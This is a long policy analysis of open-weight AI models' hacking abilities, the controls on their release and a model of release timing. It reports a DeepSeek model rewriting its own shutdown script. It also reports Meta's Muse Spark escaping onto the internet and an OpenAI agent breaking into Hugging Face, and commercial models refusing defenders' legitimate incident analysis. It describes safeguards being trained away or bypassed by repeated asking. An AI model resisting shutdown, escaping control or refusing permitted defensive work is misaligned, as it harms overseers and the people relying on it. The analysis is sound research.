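*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose the power to monitor use, improve safeguards or withdraw a model once they publish its weights. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of K3, but nobody has to install it, and existing copies of the original will still work even if Moonshot deletes its own.

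Some of a model's refusals come from filters that the provider runs around it, which are not part of the published weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, when the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI tested the effect of such filters, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Other refusals come from training and remain in the published weights, but anyone who has the weights can try to train them away.

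Honest users benefit from the same loss of control, because no supplier can change or discontinue their model. For example, the order to Anthropic would not have affected a hospital that was running an open model in June.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each fragment of text, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small part of the model chooses which groups of weights to apply to each fragment. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 27 but doesn't cut the memory needed in the same way, because the next fragment may use different groups.

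Running a single copy of K3 takes about twenty H200 chips. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

But few users have to buy the hardware, because they can rent it. Sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips have more than enough memory for K3 and would rent for about $115 an hour at the late-November price of $7.19 each. Someone willing to wait longer for answers could compress the model to half a byte per weight, which would reduce its quality somewhat, and keep it in a large server's ordinary memory. The server would have to read about 52 gigabytes from memory for every fragment it writes. At a typical 460 gigabytes a second, it could write at most nine fragments a second, which is tolerable for one question but far too slow for a long automated attack.

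Paying someone else to host an open model is even cheaper. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each attempt at a simulated attack. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cost of hardware therefore stops a teenager with a laptop from running K3, but it is a weak barrier against a criminal group with a few thousand dollars and a hosting provider that doesn't vet its customers.

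### How well Kimi K3 can hack

Four days before the weights came out, the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was clearly better than any earlier open model they had tested and clearly worse than the best closed ones.

The first test, ExploitBench, tests a model on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The score depends on how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running code of its choice on the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. K3 never reached the last stage, which the best closed models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

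The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The evaluators estimate that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who could try 22 times would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company the failures might alert somebody, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

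The evaluators call their results preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so an ordinary customer would get much less hacking help from them than the evaluators did. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models' advantage over K3 is therefore smaller for a criminal than the difference in ability, and a criminal might even get more help from K3.

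Irregular, a security testing company, ran K3 on its own machines. K3 was the first open model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. By the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one. K3 also made some progress toward finding new flaws in real software, but had no confirmed success.

These results are already becoming outdated. In December the Chinese company MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion weights. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports MiniMax's claim that in testing M4 broke published encryption schemes with no known breaks, found many serious flaws in widely used software, and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the general release and will offer them only to selected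 Chinese research institutions. These are the company's own findings, but if they are roughly right, K3's scores understate what the next open models will be able to do.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

If a developer could build refusals that nobody could remove, publication would be much less of a problem. Researchers have tried two main approaches.

One way to make published weights harder to misuse is to imitate the attacker during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt recovers less. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then bypassed this defence by changing details of the fine-tuning, and warned that such defences are easy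 to overrate.

The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million fragments of such text. However, the models could still use the information if a user put it in the prompt, and they were several hundred times smaller than K3.

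The open models people use in 2026 have no lasting protection. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove open models' safeguards quickly and easily. CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though its answer may not have been correct.

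Filtering the training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialised texts, whereas the skills of finding and fixing a software flaw are close to those of exploiting one. If MiniMax restricted M4 only by training it to refuse, users with the weights could probably undo that training.

### The decision to publish

Because few controls work after a model's weights are published, the decision to publish is the most important control point. The developer makes that decision, and a government can forbid publication. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese. The people who decide whether to publish are therefore mostly in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai.

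DeepSeek published rules for itself on 3 December 2026. A model that passes review as a hosted service no longer qualifies automatically for release as weights. The company will test models it plans to publish without the filters that protect its hosted service, on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each type of risk:

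| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least as good as the best open-weight model, but behind the frontier of hosted models | Analysis against "red lines", strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | The same approval, plus evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

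This is more careful than releasing everything, and testing without filters is the right way to judge a model that will lose them. But the comparison has the same weakness as the Diffusion Rule. Each time another company publishes a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into L1. Two companies that both follow such a policy could raise each other's limit. The committee of at least seven also comes from DeepSeek's own departments and includes outside experts only when necessary, so nobody independent has to agree.

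In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries published a draft export list with 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, but companies would face controls when they transferred the technology or deployed it on foreign servers.

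That is close to the American Diffusion Rule, which left access open but restricted possession. The draft then removes most of the restriction by offering automatic licences for open-source releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process by 22 October. Even an automatic licence creates a procedure that officials could tighten later, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

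Webster infers from the releases so far that Beijing did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers, and undercut expensive American services. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's view, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change it. If he is right, M4's reported abilities may matter more to Beijing than anything Washington does.

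### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Most developers download weights from Hugging Face, an American company that could remove a published model if the law required it. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in Tech Policy Press that removal would make a dangerous model far less convenient to obtain. He is right about casual users, but the case of Meta's first Llama model suggests that removal would not stop determined ones. Meta gave that model only to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody leaked it within about a week, and copies stayed available despite Meta's takedown requests. K3 is a much larger file, but it takes only about six hours to download at a gigabit per second, and China has its own hosting sites.

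Cloud companies are a better control point, because many people who can download K3 cannot run it. A company that offers K3 as a service can monitor requests, run its own filters and close accounts, because its customers use the model without holding the weights. This restores most of the control Moonshot gave up. Stout, who opposes restrictions on open models, also thinks that the firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse.

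This approach is limited because nobody has to use a careful host. An attacker can choose the laxest host in any country, or rent chips and run the weights privately. The provider can then see how busy the chips are, but usually not the model's output. Customer identity checks on large rentals would help, though K3 needs only sixteen chips, which is a very small order.

The Trump administration has considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). No company could honestly give such a guarantee, so most would probably drop the models, and users would move to foreign hosts or run them privately. Requiring hosts to filter dangerous requests to any powerful model, whoever made it, would keep more of the traffic where somebody can monitor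 it.

### Chips, services and known users

Chip controls still affect people who already have the weights, but they mainly limit the scale at which those people can use the model, so they do little to prevent a small hacking campaign. Limits built into the chips might eventually do more, but they are still mostly proposals.

The developer keeps some influence through the services around the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since the release. Moonshot can also deny support to a customer, or publish its next model on different terms. American export law could bar American firms from supplying some of these services to particular users, but it does not reach Moonshot's own services unless they depend on American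 suppliers.

Licence terms restrain companies that have something to lose, but they had no visible effect on the Chinese army. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission.

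Days later, Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, its ban on military use had restrained the American military, the only one likely to obey it. ChatBIT's importance is easy to exaggerate, since the evidence was a research paper about a small, dated model and did not show that any military unit had used the tool. Chinese military researchers now have much better Chinese models available.

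Controls on known users still have some value. The United States can deny such an institute chips and rented computing power. It can also forbid Americans from supporting military-intelligence work, even when the model is outside the EAR. These measures require the government to know who the user is, which is realistic for an army's research academy but not for an anonymous hacker.

### DNA synthesis and other physical steps

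A person who wants to make a pathogen eventually needs biological material as well as a model's advice, and making DNA from a digital sequence takes either a specialist company or a synthesis machine. Companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is placing them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for more rigorous screening on the grounds that AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. Screening has the advantage of working the same way whether the customer's advice came from K3, a closed model or a textbook.

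Screening DNA orders only works if nearly every supplier takes part, since a buyer needs only one careless company. Buyers could instead get a machine to make the DNA themselves, and export controls cover some of these machines. According to BlueDot, the United States requires licences to export automated synthesisers that can make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent in a single run, as well as related software. Current benchtop machines don't yet meet that standard, so the rule doesn't cover them. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would mean more paperwork for ordinary laboratories.

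Hacking with K3, by contrast, requires no material that a supplier could refuse to ship, so targets have to provide most of the protection themselves.

The remaining controls affect quite different people. The table covers three users of K3, on the assumption that American authorities and companies carry out each measure competently.

| Measure | Criminal group with no chips of its own | Chinese military institute with its own chips | Kenyan hospital using an American cloud |
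|---|---|---|---|
| Remove K3 from American download sites | Short delay | No effect | Needs another source |
| Forbid American clouds to host K3 | Moves to another host | No effect | Loses its service |
| Require clouds to check customers and filter requests | Loses the careful hosts | No effect | Some paperwork and a few wrong refusals |
| Restrict chip exports to China | No effect | Runs fewer copies | No effect |
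| Screen DNA orders | Blocks some biological plots | Little effect, as a state can make its own | No effect |

Banning American cloud providers from hosting K3 harms the hospital most and the army least. Filtering and DNA screening look much better because what they block depends on what someone is trying to do.

### Exempt, review, ban or restrict

Leaving open models unrestricted has wide support in the industry. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published compares them to open-source software, which American companies, the military and federal scientists have built on for decades. It argues that American leadership will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other organisations backed the letter. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* observes that most of the large signatories have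 a business interest in open models. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and the benefits they describe are real, but a general argument for open models doesn't settle whether a developer should publish one that breaks encryption schemes.

MacCarthy wants the government to review open models before release, as it does closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During testing, version 1.1, which is closed, got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy doesn't think that justifies testing it less thoroughly.

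Critics reply that a review is pointless if users can strip out the safeguards that the reviewers approved. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too. That is true, but it understates how much easier this is for someone who has the weights. A better answer is for reviewers to test the model with its safeguards removed and base their decision on what it can do without them.

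A review also needs consequences, so MacCarthy would ban models that fail it. He compares this to laws against guns and child abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them. The comparison works for a model that is dangerous when many unskilled people have it, because inconvenience deters such people. It is weaker for hacking by states and professional criminals, who would keep their copies while American defenders gave up theirs. MacCarthy recognises that enforcement abroad is the main gap, and proposes cooperating with China on a few shared dangers.

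Narrower bans are easier to defend. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) suggested export controls only for open models that could substantially help someone make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, whether the virus is new, extinct or held in laboratories. An essay in Just Security proposes deciding how to release each model individually. The most dangerous would go only to vetted researchers, and an independent body would oversee the developer's decision. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed release. All of these approaches depend on good tests, and if a test misses a dangerous capability, the published weights cannot be recalled.

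The last position is to restrict only Chinese models. The White House reportedly prefers bans on specific models to a blanket ban, and officials have also considered using the Entity List. The government has sound reasons to keep a rival's model out of its sensitive systems, whatever the model's hacking scores. But restricting models by nationality is a poor way to stop misuse, because a criminal can do as much damage with an equally capable American open model. Hedlin would rather have the United States make safer open models a national priority. That could draw users away from Chinese models, but anyone who prefers a less safe model could still use them.

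### The First Amendment and releases from abroad

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would face free speech objections under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

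Court precedents point in different directions on whether publishing weights is protected speech. In lawsuits over the encryption controls, two federal appeals courts treated source code as protected expression, although one later withdrew its opinion. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Weights look more like the DVD program than like source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Nobody writes weights by hand or can follow an argument in them. But researchers do publish weights to share findings, and a government that restricted models based on the opinions in their answers would be censoring speech.

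Even if weights are only partly speech, the form of a rule restricting their publication affects whether it survives in court. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they publish, and have required short deadlines for decisions and quick access to a judge. BIS's ordinary licensing would have trouble meeting these requirements, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the agency's decisions from the usual judicial review. A rule would have a much better chance of being upheld if it covered only severe capabilities confirmed by testing, and included a deadline and a right of appeal.

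None of this would have applied to Moonshot when it published K3 from China. It needed no American licence, and American courts do not extend free-speech rights to foreign organisations abroad. The American government can act only against Americans who host, download or use the model, and they do have those rights. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted concerns the government's own purchases, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Without the Chinese government's cooperation, American law can make K3 less convenient to use in some places but cannot eliminate it.

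### Dependence in poorer countries

Restrictions on open models would hurt some countries more than others. In January 2025 the United States limited some countries' access to chips, then dropped the limits in May. A government that faced those limits and cannot train a frontier model has good reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw. Sharma quotes Malaysian officials describing Chinese open models as "something you can control".

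Sharma thinks this is true of the weights but misleading about everything else. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Alibaba gives away Qwen partly to attract customers to its cloud. DeepSeek has designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it was released.

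Sharma compares this to telecommunications. Huawei and its rival ZTE sold networks to poorer countries on cheap state credit, and the buyers then found the equipment expensive to replace. The United States first budgeted $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its own rural networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion. With AI, countries would depend on new releases, because a country that has built its services around Qwen will want each new version and cannot make one itself.

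So far the comparison describes a risk more than the current situation. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and South-East Asian developers deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. If Beijing stopped open releases tomorrow, those countries would keep everything they had downloaded and fall behind gradually, whereas a customer of a hosted model could lose access in an evening. Sharma proposes that the United States offer good open models of its own, along with affordable computing power and financing. Few American companies offer this, and banning Chinese models would not provide an alternative.

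## How long withholding delays different actors

Withholding an AI model delays access to its capabilities. Other developers usually build something comparable, and the cost of doing so falls every year, so even a control that works perfectly today will eventually stop mattering. The control's value depends on how long the delay lasts, whom it affects and what defenders do in the meantime.

### Stopping proliferation or slowing it

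In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an ambitious nonproliferation effort to keep AI that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They model it on the long effort to deny such actors uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

The plan has three parts:

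- Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is, through licences, inspections and chips that report their location.
- Information security means protecting model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle.
- AI security means building safeguards into models and checking who the customers are, so that a verified virologist can get help that an anonymous account cannot.

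They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

The plan does not try to keep AI from China. Hendrycks and colleagues would deter rival superpowers separately, through the threat of sabotage. They think security good enough to stop a superpower's spies would take years and drive away much of the workforce, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They consider publishing a model a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because publishing would let terrorists download it too.

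Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks that seriously trying to prevent proliferation indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She distinguishes frontier targets, which are whatever the best systems can do at the moment, from fixed-capability targets, which are particular abilities such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage.

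Governments can keep track of the frontier because the best models always need enormous numbers of chips. A given capability starts out in the largest data centres, but a couple of years later it often runs on a good gaming chip. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

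*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion, citing an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A rule written around GPT-3's abilities would have applied to one company at first and would eventually have had to cover individuals.

This is a strong objection to permanent controls on what terrorists can do with AI, but a much weaker one to controls on the largest computing projects. Toner herself thinks chip export controls are more realistic for controlling those projects.

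### Adaptation buffers

Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies can rework their security, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases more closely and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

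Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the stage of an attack they address. For an attack on a power grid, better intrusion detection deters attempts, AI tools for defenders make more attempts fail, and spare equipment and repair plans limit the damage from those that succeed.

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supports the current practice of keeping frontier models private for a while. A government that forecasts dangerous capabilities well can also start preparing earlier. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for one such capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI has warned that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

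Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or defenders could be too slow, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. She also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and should be debating how much each extra month of delay is worth.

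### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why capabilities spread even though the leading developers stay ahead. Chips provide more computing power per dollar each year, and better methods need less of it for the same result. In their figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months.

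Over four years, those rates cut the cost by factors of about 4 and 40, or about 160 combined. That fits one of their examples fairly well: the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

This has two effects. At the same pace, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later, so more developers could afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But a developer with $100 million to spend at that point could train a model that would have cost $1.3 billion at the start, which is the performance effect. The pace may differ for language models, but the two effects should still occur together.

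Dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first at the few companies that spend the most. Governments have only a few developers to watch at that stage, and those developers can use their better models for defence. This could work well in software, where defenders with a stronger model may find flaws before attackers with a weaker one can exploit them. A better model is less reassuring in biology, where attackers may have a large natural advantage and a virus designed with an older model can remain dangerous even after defenders have a newer one.

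### The lag between closed and open models

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On AISI's simulated company networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Open models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

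Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2, now has a successor, K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 is one of the models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so about five months after the order, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open models have become better at hacking.

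The lag is similar for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months if the open model's score only had to be statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's, and six months if it had to be higher. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 at hacking.

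These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI adds that leading companies do not always release their best models, so open models may be further behind the companies' internal models.

Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates from the developers' advertised prices that hacking tasks both models always solved cost about $15 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, the estimates were $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year.

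### How long each group waits

The date of an open release does not show when a particular group can use a comparable model. An intelligence service may have stolen one earlier, while a small hospital may need another year to get one working. Commey models these waits separately for three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal, copy or buy their way to a substitute.
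- Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect software and networks, often with little money.
- Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to find one.

When a developer withholds an AI model, each group looks for a substitute. In Commey's analysis, a group's chance of finding one in any short period stays the same however long it has searched. This chance is expressed as a yearly rate, and the average wait is one divided by that rate. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

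The rates for different routes add. Suppose the adversaries' 0.95 consisted of 0.50 from foreign open models, 0.25 from distillation and 0.20 from theft. The adversaries would still have the other routes if security against theft were perfect, so the total would fall only to 0.75 and the average wait would lengthen by about three months, to 1.33 years.

The next step is to work out how much release would add. After *t* years, the chance that a group with rate λ still has no substitute is e^(−λt). If the model's capability is worth *q* to everyone who has it, then on average release adds:

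q × e^(−λt)

Release adds nothing for those who would have found a substitute by then anyway.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Added by release after one year | Added after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunists with no substitute | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly q | Nearly q |

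On these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders longer than it delays sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would find a substitute.

The result depends on who finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at a rate of 0.2. After a year, release adds 0.82q for the adversaries and only 0.22q for the defenders.

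### Why faster adversaries do not settle the question

The first two rows of the table seem to favour release, but the third does not. Suppose a given amount of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After a year, defenders have gained 0.11q more from release than sophisticated adversaries have. But opportunists have gained nearly all of q, so release does more harm than good if they cause even a ninth as much harm as sophisticated adversaries would with the same capability.

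Attack may also be more effective than defence. If adversaries do twice as much harm with a given capability as defenders prevent, their 0.39q counts as 0.77q, which outweighs the defenders' 0.50q even without counting opportunists. Commey also applies a one-time penalty to release for irreversibility, because nobody can recall published weights.

The measured lags complicate the argument about opportunists, who do not need to steal anything if Moonshot publishes a comparable model that they can download on the same day as everybody else. Commey's model treats each group's search as independent and leaves out such shared events, as Commey acknowledges. If a comparable open model will appear in five months, withholding delays opportunists by only five months.

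The model uses a discount rate of 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 70 per cent as much as harm today. At that rate, five months of steady misuse counts about a seventh as much as misuse that continues forever. The case for withholding therefore seems weaker for an AI model that others will soon match than for one that nobody else is close to matching.

Commey also works out when faster adversaries should change the decision. In a simplified version of the model, harm and protection grow in proportion to capability. The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less withholding achieves, so release looks steadily better. It may overtake controlled access at one particular rate:

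λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate and θ is a ratio. The numerator is how much worse release would be than controlled access if adversaries could never find a substitute. The denominator is the total harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start.

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.53 a year, so release is better if adversaries wait less than 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and release is better only if their average wait is less than about four months. If θ is 1 or more, controlled access is better however short their wait. θ can be that high if opportunists' misuse is severe or if being unable to undo a release causes a large loss.

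### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders and publish it later. This helps only if they finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the planned release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the period lasts τ years, the chance that a typical deployment is in time is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

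| Defenders' average deployment time | Adversaries' average wait | Length of the period | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.05 years | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months | 1.05 years | 5 months | 55% |
| 2 years | 1.05 years | 1 year | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

In the last row, even an unlimited period would leave the chance at about 11 per cent. Extending the period barely helps because defenders who need two years will usually lose to adversaries who need three months. Paying to deploy fixes would probably help more.

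Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest real example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an account by Anthropic staff, reports that the defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview in April found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted about four months, until Anthropic's competitor Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's tests.

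GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may not be equally capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. But an open model can be dangerous to an unpatched network without matching Mythos Preview in everything.

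Defenders who find 10,000 flaws still have to fix them and get the fixes to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it, so the number of updated machines is a better measure of defenders' head start than the number of flaws found.

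In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check such findings and pass them to the organisations that need them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

Hosted models can also fail defenders who already have access. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, working through more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one incident, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but it suggests that important defenders should keep a model they can run themselves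 in reserve.

### Assumptions and possible measurements

Commey chose the model's numbers to illustrate how it works and did not estimate them from data. Researchers could measure several of them.

| Input | Commey's assumption | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' average wait | 1.05 years | Known thefts, distillation campaigns and foreign releases |
| Defenders' average wait | 1.43 years | Dates when small organisations first have a usable model |
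| Time to deploy protection | About 5 months | Dates when fixes reach users |
| Opportunistic misuse that removable safeguards deter | 62% | Tests with ordinary users |
| Defensive work lost to those safeguards | 13% | Refusals of legitimate security work |
| Harm by opportunists | 0.62 a year, in arbitrary units | Attacks before and after a release, though other causes are hard to rule out |
| Cost of irreversibility | 0.38, in the same units | Mostly judgement |

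The adversaries' delay may be the hardest of the first five to establish, because a successful thief has strong reason to hide the theft. The AISI and Epoch AI figures roughly indicate when substitutes become public, but not when any group can use one effectively.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The full model compares four policies. The developer can control access to the AI model, give it to defenders first, publish it with safeguards that skilled users can remove, or publish it with almost no safeguards. With Commey's starting numbers, giving it to defenders first scores best at −1.07, followed by publishing with removable safeguards at −1.11, controlling access at −1.46, and publishing with almost no safeguards at −1.96.

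The best head start in this calculation lasts about 1.7 years. Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation, since it is close to the model's two-year limit. It is also much longer than the measured lag, so in practice a competitor would probably end the head start early.

Commey's equations give these results when one input changes and the others keep their starting values:

| Change | Best policy |
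|---|---|
| None | Defenders first |
| Harm by opportunists falls from 0.62 to 0.3 | Publish with safeguards |
| Harm by opportunists falls to 0.1 | Publish with few safeguards |
| Harm by opportunists rises to 1.6 | Controlled access |
| Adversaries wait 8 months on average instead of 1.05 years | Publish with safeguards |
| Defenders need 2 years to deploy protection instead of 5 months | Publish with safeguards |
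| Cost of irreversibility rises from 0.38 to 1.3 | Controlled access |

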